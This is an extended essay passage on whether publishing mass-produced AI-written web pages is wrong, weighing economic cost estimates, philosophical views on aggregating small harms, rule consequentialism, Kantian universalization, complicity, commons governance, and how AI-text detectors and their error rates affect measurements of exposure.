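Parfit's version is about people who fish on the same lake. Each catches more by not limiting their fishing, but reduces the total catch by a much larger amount. They think their effect on each of the others is too small to matter, and after a few seasons they can't feed their families.

The economic argument also depends on full aggregation. It involves pricing every loss and adding up the prices, so ten seconds lost by each of 360 people counts the same as an hour lost by one person.

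### What email spam costs

The best-known estimate of this kind is for email. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise. It puts that revenue at about $200 million, based on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spam operations.

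Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, divides the cost of spam into technology and users' time. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a blog that calls the estimate "junk research", explains how the paper values users' time. Of 90 billion spam messages a day, 1.2% reach an inbox, and each of those takes about five seconds to delete. Deleting them takes 547.5 million hours a year, worth $13.7 billion at $25 an hour. The rest of the estimate, roughly $6 billion, is for technology.

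The division is correct, but some of the inputs are uncertain. If deleting a message takes one second instead of five, the ratio falls to about 45 to 1. Digitopoly gives the spammers' benefit as around $300 million, which would make the ratio 67 to 1. The 90 billion messages also look like a worldwide total, because Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) says that about 100 billion are sent every day. If so, the calculation values time lost worldwide at an American wage and counts it all as a cost to Americans. If Americans received only a quarter of those messages, the ratio would be a little under 50 to 1. Spam probably costs other people tens of times what it earns, but the inputs don't support a figure as precise as 100 to 1.

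An earlier version of *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) also puts the cost of spam at $100 for every $1, but measures it against spammers' profit. That is at least 100 times the ratio for car pollution and three times the ratio for car theft. The published version uses gross revenue, which is larger than profit, so its ratio would be higher if it used profit.

The figure doesn't carry over to web pages, mainly because spammers earn so little from each message. On these numbers, they make about a twentieth of a cent from each message that reaches an inbox, while five seconds of the recipient's time is worth 3.5 cents. A web page that earns $10 in advertising per thousand views makes one cent per view. If each view also wasted five seconds, valued at the same wage, the cost would be only 3.5 times the income.

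Removing spam also leaves people with fewer emails, whereas removing a page from search results moves another one up, and that one may be no better. Conversable Economist reports that global email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer was taken down in 2009.

Searchers are also looking for something, and the page may provide it. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat spam that isn't deceptive or malicious as ordinary advertising, and argue that a significant number of people want to receive it. If that is true of email nobody requested, it is surely true of many pages that people find by searching.

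### The break-even delay

We can make a similar calculation for a web publisher, using illustrative figures rather than estimates. Suppose a site gets 200,000 visits a year from search and earns $10 per thousand visits, or $2,000 a year. If each visit wastes ten seconds compared with the page the searcher would have opened instead, searchers lose about 556 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $11,100, more than five times what the publisher earns.

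The break-even delay is the number of wasted seconds per visit at which the cost equals the income. Here each visit earns one cent, and $20 an hour is about 0.56 cents a second, so the break-even delay is 1.8 seconds. In general:

break-even delay in seconds = 3.6 × income per thousand visits ÷ hourly value of time

As before, the number of visits cancels out. The table gives the result for other rates.

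| Income per thousand visits | Time worth $10 an hour | Time worth $20 an hour | Time worth $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| $10 | 3.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| $30 | 10.8 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

Most of these delays are shorter than the time it takes to open a page, see that it is useless and go back, so a page even slightly worse than the ones it displaces will usually fail the test.

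Wrong answers could matter more than wasted seconds. If one visitor in a thousand follows bad advice and loses an hour, the average loss is 3.6 seconds a visit, twice the break-even delay in the main example. That would mean 200 people a year each losing an hour, which is a nuisance for them.

The result reverses if the page is better than the ones it displaced. If it saves each visitor five seconds, searchers gain 278 hours, worth about $5,600, on top of whatever the publisher earns. A page can also help most visitors and still cause a net loss. If 70% of them save five seconds but the other 30% lose twenty, the average loss is 2.5 seconds a visit, worth about $2,800 a year, which exceeds the publisher's income of $2,000.

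The calculation also has to subtract what other publishers lose. If the displaced pages would have earned $6 per thousand from the same visits, their owners lose $1,200. The net gain is then $800, and the break-even delay falls from 1.8 seconds to 0.7. If the displaced pages would have earned the same $10, there is no net gain, and any delay makes the new page a net loss. If they would have earned more than $10, perhaps because they used a better advertising network, the new page is a net loss even if it is just as good, so the publisher would have to show that it is better.

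## The view that scattered small losses should not simply be summed

The break-even table treats ten seconds lost by each of 360 people as one lost hour. Some philosophers reject that step, because nobody in the crowd has lost an hour. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) uses two choices to distinguish the possible positions. In the first, you can save either one person from death or some number of people from paralysis. In the second, you can save either one person from death or some number of people from a mild headache. Full aggregators think you should save the group in both cases if it is large enough. Anti-aggregationists would always save the dying person, because they think that person has the strongest claim and numbers don't matter. Limited aggregationists think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but that no number of headaches can.

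None of these philosophers discusses web pages, so applying their ideas to publishers takes some extrapolation.

### "Worse for whom?"

*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) describes six people who will die without a certain drug. One, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance of surviving. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

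Suppose David owns the drug, and someone tells him that five deaths are worse than one. David can ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, and so would David. Taurek thinks that David does nothing wrong by keeping the drug, and that another owner who liked David could give it to him. Adding up losses makes sense for valuable objects in a burning house, where anyone would save five instead of one. But a person's loss matters to Taurek because of what it means to that person, and nobody suffers all five losses.

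Taurek applies the same reasoning to small harms. Any number of people can have a minor headache without anyone having a migraine, so he thinks it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask one person to bear severe pain to spare each of its members a lesser pain. Similarly, nobody loses 556 hours when 200,000 visitors to a website lose ten seconds each.

David's case gives publishers less support than it seems to, because David keeps something he owns, while a publisher takes a place in search results that other people also rely on. Taurek treats shared resources differently. In another example, a volcano threatens an island, with a large group waiting at the north end and a handful at the south. Taurek accepts that the captain of the only rescue ship may have a duty to sail north if the islanders share the ship and would have agreed to a policy of rescuing the larger group before they knew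 where they would be. Each would have agreed in order to improve their own chances, without having to believe that many lives are worth more than a few.

Searchers are in a similar position. They don't know what they will look up next month, so each has a selfish reason to want useful pages at the top. The comparison is imperfect, because the results belong to Google rather than to the people who use them. Taurek also points out that people who already live at the south end have less reason to accept the policy. Content farm owners are like these residents, because they already know that ranking useful pages first would work against them.

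### Jones and the World Cup

The best-known case against adding up inconvenience comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can't free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match with a huge audience has an hour left. Jones's injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* and doubts that it captures a commonly held conviction.

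Scanlon's example draws on his theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so a viewer can complain of missing fifteen minutes of football but not of the whole audience's loss, while Jones can complain of an hour of agony.

Munoz-Dardé (2019) explains in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* that Scanlon's account of what we owe to each other rules out direct appeals to impersonal values such as natural beauty or cultural goods. On this account, harm to the information commons, such as a duller or less reliable web, would presumably count only through the people it makes worse off.

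In a passage that Tomlin quotes, Scanlon does allow us to count the people on each side if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Most of the later debate has been about what "relevant" means.

### Which claims are relevant

Frances Kamm proposes a "Principle of Irrelevant Utilities", which excludes some gains and losses from a decision because other people have so much more at stake. Suppose you can either save one dying person or save another and cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives.

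Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed the idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and two claims compete if they cannot both be satisfied. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help. Voorhoeve treats a claim as relevant only when it is "sufficiently strong" in comparison with the strongest claim it competes against. The principle favours the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

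Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a claim is "sufficiently strong". Suppose the person with the weaker claim has as much concern for their own well-being as morality permits, and as little for a stranger's as it requires. Their claim is relevant if they could then treat it as at least as important as the strongest competing claim. Otherwise it is irrelevant, however many people share it. For example, someone may save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

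Many people seem to share these judgments. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but no number of headaches could, and 31% thought that no number of either could. Fewer than 5% thought enough headaches could outweigh a death, as Norcross does. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative even of philosophers.

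Voorhoeve's paper deals with public bodies that relieve natural harms and know what the results will be, whereas a publisher of mass AI content causes the harm and can only guess at the results. Most people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent it, a view that would strengthen searchers' claims against the publisher.

### Three publishers

Suppose three people run websites that earn $10 per thousand visits and waste ten seconds of each visitor's time. The first is a hobbyist with a good salary who earns an extra $2,000 a year from 200,000 visits. The second is a full-time publisher with no other work who earns $40,000 a year from four million visits. The third is a careless publisher with the same income and traffic as the hobbyist, but some of the site's household tips involve mixing cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas. On average, one visitor in 100,000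 is badly hurt.

These are the rates from the break-even example, so all three fail the full aggregator's test when time is valued at $20 an hour. The other views give different results.

| Publisher | Anti-aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | May publish | Depends on how much the income matters |
| Full-time publisher | May publish, unless someone else loses as much | Wasted seconds don't count, but another person's livelihood does |
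| Careless publisher | Must not publish, if someone will be badly hurt | Must not publish, if someone will be badly hurt |

The anti-aggregationist's answer to the hobbyist case is hard to accept. A reader's loss of ten seconds is smaller than a publisher's gain of $2,000, but it is also smaller than a gain of $20. Almost any publisher who makes money would therefore be doing nothing wrong, as long as no single reader loses much.

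A limited aggregationist ignores small claims only when they compete with a much larger one. Ten seconds looks irrelevant to $2,000, because it would be mean to deny a stranger that much to save yourself ten seconds. But the hobbyist can decide about each page separately. A typical page with 20 visits a month earns $2.40 a year and wastes 40 minutes of visitors' time. You wouldn't wrong a well-paid stranger by keeping ten seconds to yourself when they could have gained $2.40. The seconds are therefore relevant to the income from a single page, and together they outweigh it, since 40 minutes is worth about $13.

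The full-time publisher could fairly object that the same reasoning would justify taking away a whole livelihood $2.40 at a time. This suggests judging the site as a whole. Even then, the strength of a claim depends on well-being rather than the dollar amount. An extra $2,000 matters less to someone with a good salary than to someone behind on the rent. It also matters less if the hobbyist could earn $1,500 in the same hours some other way, since only $500 is then at stake.

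Some searchers lose more than ten seconds. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that bad advice on the hobbyist's site wastes an hour for each of 200 people a year. Many of us would think we could permissibly refuse to give a financially comfortable stranger an hour of our time, even if that hour would earn them $2,000. If so, those lost hours count towards the total, and at $20 each they come to $4,000.

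A full-time publisher has a much better defence against complaints from searchers, but not against complaints from other publishers. David Bruns was making his living from Exceljet when Causal copied the site's list of pages. If a new site takes most of its visitors from one such person, both publishers' livelihoods are at stake. If it takes them evenly from 10,000 sites, each owner loses about $4, which is too little to count against a livelihood. So on these views, ruining one competitor is worse than taking the same number of visits from thousands.

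Kamm would presumably not let wasted seconds break a tie between two livelihoods. Such cases are awkward for limited aggregationists generally. Hart argues in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* that the two standard versions of limited aggregation can't match our intuitions about ties without giving up intuitions about other important cases.

### Trouble with mixed groups

The most serious objections concern groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who can rescue either 100 people from a mild impairment or ten from a severe one. Their ethics adviser sends them to the hundred. On the way, they learn that a dying person has joined that group, and the adviser tells them to turn round, even though keeping going would also save the dying person. The adviser reasons that mild impairments are irrelevant to death, so the hundred no longer count,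 and that the ten severe impairments outweigh one death.

The adviser went wrong by comparing each claim with the strongest one on either side. Comparing it only with the strongest claim on the opposing side leads to a different absurdity. Suppose one group contains a dying person and a mildly impaired person, and the other contains ten severely impaired people and a billion mildly impaired people. The one mild impairment counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. If the choice between the death and the ten severe impairments was close, the one mild impairment could decide it. Tomlin had been ready to accept this test of which claims are relevant until he worked out these cases. He concluded that we must either accept full aggregation or look for a different version of limited aggregation.

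Neither problem arises when we weigh one publisher's claim against the claims of many searchers, because adding another harmed searcher never strengthens the publisher's case, whichever comparison we use. But most real pages probably help some visitors and mislead others, which puts people with claims of various strengths on both sides.

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, raises a related dilemma, which Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates with hospital wards. Suppose that four lost limbs weigh as much as one death and four lost fingers as much as one case of paraplegia, while lost fingers are irrelevant to death. A hospital should then help five people who will each lose a limb before one dying person, and a thousand who will each lose a finger before a hundred who face paraplegia. Suppose the two wards with priority are then merged into one, and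 the other two into another. If the first merged ward still has priority, the hospital lets one person die and a hundred become paraplegic to save five limbs and a thousand fingers. If the second has priority instead, two groups that should not have been helped first separately gain priority merely by being combined.

Hart accepts the reversal and argues that every limited aggregationist must too. If the same patients are paired differently, with the dying person against the lost fingers and the paraplegias against the lost limbs, the other side wins both comparisons. Hart thinks values don't always combine neatly, just as a football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to one that plays well together.

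The comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because patients don't affect each other's injuries the way teammates affect each other's play. A limited aggregationist can reply that whether an injury counts does change, since it depends on the competing claims. This reply is consistent, but it mostly restates the view.

In a recent draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Patrick Wu argues against limited aggregation with an example in which a show starts a few minutes late for more people than there are atoms in the observable universe. If that is a moral catastrophe, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we shouldn't rely on them to justify ignoring headaches. If it hardly matters, then small harms don't add up even when nothing larger competes with them. Wu finds the answer "it depends on the alternatives" baffling, and thinks we must either always add harms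 up or never do so.

Wu prefers never adding losses together, but the draft shows that this doesn't require always favouring the person with most at stake. It seems right to give Alice $1,000 rather than give Carol $900, but also to give Bob and Carol $900 each rather than give Alice $1,000. Wu explains this without adding. We can answer either Bob's complaint or Carol's by pointing to Alice's interest, but not both, so helping Alice leaves someone with an unanswered complaint about $900. If we help Bob and Carol, we can at least answer Alice by pointing to someone with nearly as much at stake. By the same reasoning, a publisher who gains $1,000 by taking $900 from each of two rivals has acted badly. The argument doesn't help searchers who each lose ten seconds, because each still has only a tiny complaint.

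Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Mann (2026) defends limited aggregation against prominent objections, while *Partial Aggregation*, a workshop programme (Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé, 2025), lists as an open question whether the view is consistent.

### When nobody knows who will be hurt

The careless publisher's case seemed easy because we supposed that someone would be badly hurt. Beforehand, though, each of the 200,000 visitors has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being badly hurt. If we discount each visitor's claim by that probability, every claim is tiny, and an anti-aggregationist would have to let the publisher carry on.

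Tomlin mentions that Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to set aside many people's low risks of death when one person faces certain serious harm. Losing $2,000 of spare income isn't a serious harm, so his reasoning wouldn't protect the careless publisher. It might protect someone whose livelihood was at stake.

Voorhoeve's remarks about public health support the opposite conclusion. A cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection. In a large enough population, this will almost certainly happen to someone, and Voorhoeve thinks the resulting burdens create relevant claims even though the complication is rare. The careless publisher has about an 86% chance of badly hurting at least one visitor in a year, and on this approach, being unable to identify the victim beforehand does not excuse the publisher.

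Taken too far, this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since any popular recipe site will eventually contribute to a kitchen fire. A sensible limit is to count only the risk a page adds compared with the pages it displaces. If it displaced a tutorial that warned against mixing the products, all of the risk it poses counts.

It also matters whether the publisher is deciding about one page or the whole site. A page with 240 visits a year has about a 1 in 400 chance of hurting anyone, and the publisher might think that risk worth taking for the convenience of the other readers. But if the publisher makes the same decision for every page on the site, a serious injury becomes likely.

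A later objection to limited aggregation also involves risk and repeated decisions. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from risk that no adequate version of the view is possible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk, and that limited aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about choices made over time, which Wu rejects on other grounds. Whoever is right, the careless publisher is one person who planned the whole site and knows roughly how many visits it gets, so it would be strange to let that person assess the danger one page at a time.

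### Five hours a year

Taurek refuses to add up different people's losses, but does not object to adding up losses within one life. A person who has a headache every day suffers all of those headaches. According to Tomlin, Scanlon and the philosopher Larry Temkin both allow that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant when weighed against a death, even if no single ailment is. For repeated decisions of this kind, Tomlin thinks it is better to apply the test of relevance to the whole policy or sequence than to each decision.

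A person who loses ten seconds in each of five searches a day loses 18,250 seconds a year, or about five hours. Anti-aggregationists can count all of that time, but they can't hold the hobbyist responsible for all of it, because the hobbyist may have taken only ten seconds from that person.

Ownership is more concentrated than the number of sites suggests, but each operator's share of a reader's loss is still small. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French AI-written news sites that Manach counted. If 300 operators shared responsibility equally for a French reader's five lost hours, each would be responsible for about a minute. Google has more influence over the total because it ranks the results in all five daily searches. It can therefore be answerable to each searcher for hours of lost time, even when no publisher is.

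In Scanlon's theory, people object to principles rather than single acts, which gives another way to connect the five hours to publishers. Under a principle that lets anyone fill the results with poor pages, each searcher loses five hours a year, or $100 at $20 an hour. Forbidding this would cost the hobbyist $2,000, so the hobbyist still has more to lose than any one searcher. A strict anti-aggregationist would therefore still allow the practice, at least where nobody loses more than $100 from it.

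For a limited aggregationist, the larger total can change the answer. You don't wrong a well-paid stranger by refusing to give up five hours a year to get them an extra $2,000, so the five hours are relevant, and there are far more searchers than publishers. It is less clear whether refusing would wrong a stranger who would otherwise lose their livelihood. People disagree about how much we must give up for strangers. Taurek wouldn't expect anyone to lose an arm to save his life, but he admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile people's differing attitudes.

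## The view that the practice should be judged, not the single page

Some philosophers judge a practice as a whole instead of weighing what one page earns against the harm it does to searchers. They find it less odd than Jake Ward did that something acceptable when done once should become unethical at scale. Some ask what would happen if people in general felt free to publish such pages. Others ask whether a publisher has joined in a harm that many people do together.

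### Choosing the rule

Rule consequentialists use consequences to choose rules and then use the rules to judge acts. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the view, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if "the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation" accepted it.

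A society might teach a permissive rule, under which anyone may publish any number of pages as long as no single page does noticeable harm. Or it might teach a stricter rule, under which people may publish a page only if someone has checked it and it offers readers something they couldn't easily find already. Most of a content farm's pages satisfy the permissive rule because hardly anyone sees them. But if most people accepted that rule, search results would fill with copies of copies. A rule consequentialist will therefore prefer the stricter rule, unless it would also keep out many useful pages.

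Publishers could instead work out the effects of each page themselves. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker gives several reasons to distrust this method, including that people's calculations tend to favour themselves. Most people, for example, believe that the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. A publisher estimating whether its pages are better than the ones they displace is at least as likely to be biased.

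Critics used to object that rule consequentialism collapses into judging acts one by one, since a rule with an exception for every harmless case would always produce better results than a simple rule. Hooker replies that people would be tempted to apply the exceptions to themselves and would lose the trust of others. A ban on mass-produced pages "unless the page makes no difference" would stop almost nobody, because publishers could truthfully claim the exception for nearly every page. Complicated rules are also harder to teach. If a complex code would do five more units of good than a simple one, but the extra burden of teaching it would do six units of harm, the simple code is better.

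Hooker's formula assumes that an overwhelming majority, perhaps 90%, accept the code, because a code that everyone accepted would need no rules about punishment. The remaining 10% matter on the web because a few hundred operators can run thousands of sites and undo much of what everyone else achieves by following the rule. Any useful code would therefore need penalties, such as lower rankings.

Judging rules doesn't settle whether to add up benefits and harms to different people. Hooker adds them up when comparing codes, while Scanlon judges rules by each person's own objection to them.

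### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to act on a policy, or "maxim", that you could not will as a universal law. His best-known example is borrowing money with a false promise to repay it. The lie succeeds only because most other people keep their promises, and if everyone who needed money told it, nobody would believe it. Korsgaard, in an essay on Kant's formula, interprets the problem as a practical one, in that the action would stop serving your purpose if everyone used it for that purpose.

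A content farm may rely on other publishers in the same way. Suppose a good page saves a searcher five minutes, a useless one wastes a minute, and asking a chatbot instead would save two minutes on average. If *q* is the share of good pages among those a searcher opens, then:

average time saved by searching = 5*q* − (1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 1 minutes

When 80% of the pages are good, searching saves 3.8 minutes, so people keep searching and content farms get visitors. If the share falls below half, searching saves less than two minutes and people do better with the chatbot. The farms then lose their visitors, and so do all the other sites. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a content farm can benefit from trust that better publishers have earned.

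Still, a policy that would fail if everyone followed it isn't necessarily wrong. A blogger might write only about subjects that nobody else has covered. If everyone did that, those subjects would soon be crowded and the plan would fail, but the blogger harms no one. We also need to ask who would be worse off if everyone followed the policy.

Many people seem to reason this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) described a lake where twenty people are on holiday and a new hook lets them catch many more fish. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. When the other nineteen had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it. When the others wanted to use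 it but were holding back to protect the fish, only 44% did, although John would do no damage in either case.

In another version, John runs a tour boat, and too much of a new motor oil would kill the fish but not hurt his business. Judgments changed in much the same way, so participants apparently cared about everyone's welfare and not just whether John's plan would defeat itself. But in a later experiment, 55% of participants accepted John's plan no matter how many others were interested, and 18% always rejected it. These findings describe how people judge such cases and don't establish whether their judgments are right.

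The researchers distinguish "What if everyone did that?" from "What if everyone felt free to do that?" Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but people are already free to become dentists and few want to. The harm depends on how many people would use the freedom. This gives Ward at least a partial answer. When each article cost a writer's fee, few people wanted to publish 1,800 of them. At two cents each, many more do, so a permission that once did little harm can now do a lot.

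Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do something is most useful when harm begins only after many people have acted, as in the fishing example. Levine and colleagues contrast this with littering, where each piece makes things slightly worse. The time wasted on bad pages is more like litter, since even the first bad page in the top ten wastes some. The question is more useful for judging the loss of trust in search results, because one bad page hardly affects trust but a large number can destroy it.

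### Have unconnected publishers joined in anything?

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be responsible for a collective harm even if their own contribution made no difference to it. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, where the firestorm would have been just as terrible if any one crew had not taken part. Under his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, anyone who deliberately takes part in a wrong is also answerable for what the other participants do. The participants are connected because each intends to do their part in something shared, as when one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic.

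This view is easy to apply within a single company. An editor at a content farm can't escape responsibility by saying someone else chose the subjects. Kutz considers a similar excuse from Miriam, a pacifist who researches technology with likely military uses and says she only works in the lab. He replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Separate content farms are harder to connect. They compete for the same places in search results, and each would earn more if the others closed, so they don't share a plan. Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, recognises the same difficulty with pollution. Polluters together do serious harm but don't intend to take part in a collective act of polluting, so the usual basis for the Complicity Principle is missing.

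Kutz therefore offers a weaker, "quasi-participatory" basis, which Hormio (2017) applies to climate change in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*. Kutz's example is gun sellers who are indifferent to the violence that follows from their trade. They have no common plan, but they share trade networks, lobbying efforts, manufacturing standards and the belief that selling guns is acceptable.

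Mass publishers share some of this. They use the same writing tools and advertising networks, and some exchange methods on forums. Ward encouraged others to copy him. Sites that sell links through a common network come even closer to joint action, whereas someone who thinks of the same scheme alone and tells nobody hardly takes part in joint action. On Kutz's account, some publishers are complicit, but the case against them is much weaker than against a bomber crew.

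Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. This would cover the lone publisher, if publishing counts as participating, but it might also cover advertisers and the companies that sell the software. Leist (2014), in *Why Participate in Pro-Environmental Action?*, bases responsibility on taking advantage of what other people do together. That fits content farms better, since they profit from trust that others maintain, whether or not the farms are connected to one another.

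Even a complicit publisher isn't to blame for everything that is wrong with search. Hormio discusses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's point that we can blame a bomber for taking part in the destruction of a city without blaming that person for all of it.

### What a commons can run out of

Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture that any herder may use. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. The herders therefore keep adding cows until overgrazing ruins the pasture. Hardin thought the main ways to prevent this were private ownership and government control.

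Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often manage it themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, rules users help make, monitoring, and penalties that start small and increase for repeat offenders.

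The open web has few of these features. Anyone can register a domain name, publishers mostly don't know one another, and searchers don't write Google's ranking rules. Wikipedia and many forums are much more like Törbel, because their members write rules, check one another's contributions and exclude people who keep breaking the rules. Ostrom's findings are therefore more encouraging for those sites than for search results.

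Information also differs from grass. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Charlotte Hess and Ostrom explain that one person's use of knowledge generally leaves no less of it for others. A million people can read an Excel tutorial without making it less useful to the next reader. Their visits may use up server capacity, but the text remains intact. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated programs collecting text from Wikimedia's sites have made it harder to serve human readers at busy times.

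Attention can also run out. A searcher who spends a minute on a useless page can't spend it on a good one. Volunteers who maintain shared sites also have limited time, and checking AI-generated text is slow because, as Noroozian and colleagues note, it often looks convincing despite serious errors. Small groups, such as the editors of an encyclopedia in a minority language, have the least time to spare.

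Readers can also lose trust in search results and give up on them. Honest publishers then suffer as much as content farms, because those readers don't open the good pages either.

The reward for original work may be the most important loss. Suppose a tutorial takes $200 worth of someone's time and would attract 150,000 visits over the years, earning $300 at $2 per thousand. If a two-cent rewrite takes half the visits, the original earns only $150, and its author has no financial reason to write another. Eventually the rewriter has nothing new to copy. Whether mass-produced pages have reduced the supply of original work is a separate, empirical question.

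### Three hard cases

If someone uses AI to write one page about removing limescale from a kettle, checks every step and publishes it, hardly anyone would object, but there may already be hundreds of good pages on the subject. A thousand careful people who each add one more create much the same clutter as one operator who adds a thousand. Strictly speaking, even an accurate page can break a rule against publishing what readers can already find easily. But a rule that discouraged beginners from publishing honest work would probably do more harm than the clutter, so the best code would tolerate such pages.

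A charity might use AI to translate a thousand first-aid articles into a language that has very few, and pay fluent speakers to check them. Readers would benefit greatly if everyone felt free to do this, so a limit on the number of pages would be a bad rule. But if nobody checked the translations, the same project could be dangerous, because readers would have few other pages to compare them with.

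Judging the practice makes the most difference when a publisher produces a thousand near-duplicates that answer the same few questions. The publisher can say of almost any one of them, perhaps correctly, that nobody saw it or that another content farm's page would have taken its place. But if publishers generally felt free to do this, near-duplicates would crowd out better pages, which makes the practice wrong on Hooker's theory. Each publisher would also gain little once the others had done the same, which makes it wrong on Korsgaard's reading of Kant.

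### Who chooses the description?

Ward could describe his project as answering questions that people type into Google, which sounds like something everyone should feel free to do. Bruns could describe the same project as rewriting a competitor's site to take its visitors. If our judgment of the project depends on which description we use, a publisher can choose a flattering one. Pauer-Studer points out that people who are open to blame tend to do this.

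A very narrow description can also make a wrong act seem permissible. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) discusses Parfit's example of a thief who steals only from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could accept everyone following this policy, because almost nobody would have the chance to act on it. A publisher could likewise adopt a policy of copying only Excel sites founded in 2012.

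Parfit answers that we should describe the act by its morally relevant features, such as that the thief is stealing for amusement from someone no richer. But according to the post, we then need another moral theory to identify the relevant features, and that theory, rather than Kant's formula, determines whether the act is wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive all of morality from Kant's formula.

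Rule consequentialists have a better answer, because they can treat a narrow description as an exception to a rule and ask what would happen if people generally accepted the exception. If one publisher may invent a policy that fits only its own case, so may every other publisher, and the result is the same as having no rule. "Answering questions that people search for" is too broad a description because it covers both the checked translations and the near-duplicates, and a rule that distinguished between them would have better results. So the right description includes the details that affect the results, but no more than people can learn and apply honestly.

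This still leaves room for disagreement, for example about how much a page must add to what is already available. When two codes seem equally good, Hooker recommends the one closer to conventional morality, because large changes tend to have unexpected bad effects. His advice is less helpful here, since people have had only a few years to form conventions about publishing thousands of AI-written pages.

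## How much AI-written text reaches people who search

The harm that mass-produced pages do to searchers depends on how often searchers see them. AI text's share of the pages that search engines show people (exposure) therefore matters more than its share of everything on the web (prevalence), but fewer researchers have measured exposure. Recent estimates of prevalence vary from 10% to 50%, mostly because they count different things.

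### How detectors work and fail

Researchers can't check millions of pages by hand, so they use detectors, programs that score a text for signs of AI authorship. Developers train some detectors on examples they have labelled as human or AI. Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, is trained this way and scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used, needs no labelled examples. It runs a text through two similar language models and uses one to score how improbable the actual words are. It then divides that score by the same model's score for the words the other model would have predicted. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to choose predictable words. The method can fail on famous texts. He and Govindan found that their system classed htmlbible.com as an AI site, because the Bible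 appears so often in training data that its words are predictable to the models.

A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI-written, and a false negative is an AI text that it misses. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On one standard test, cutting Binoculars' false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised its false negative rate from 20% to 27%.

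Suppose a detector with those stricter settings checks 1,000 sites, of which 50 are AI-written. It catches about 36 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 950 human-written sites, so it reports 46, or 4.6%. That is close to the true 5% only because the misses and false positives nearly cancel out, and about a fifth of the flagged sites are human-written. If 400 of the 1,000 sites were AI-written, the detector would catch 292 and wrongly flag six, reporting 30% instead of 40%. As AI text becomes more common, false positives distort the total less and misses distort it more.

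Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

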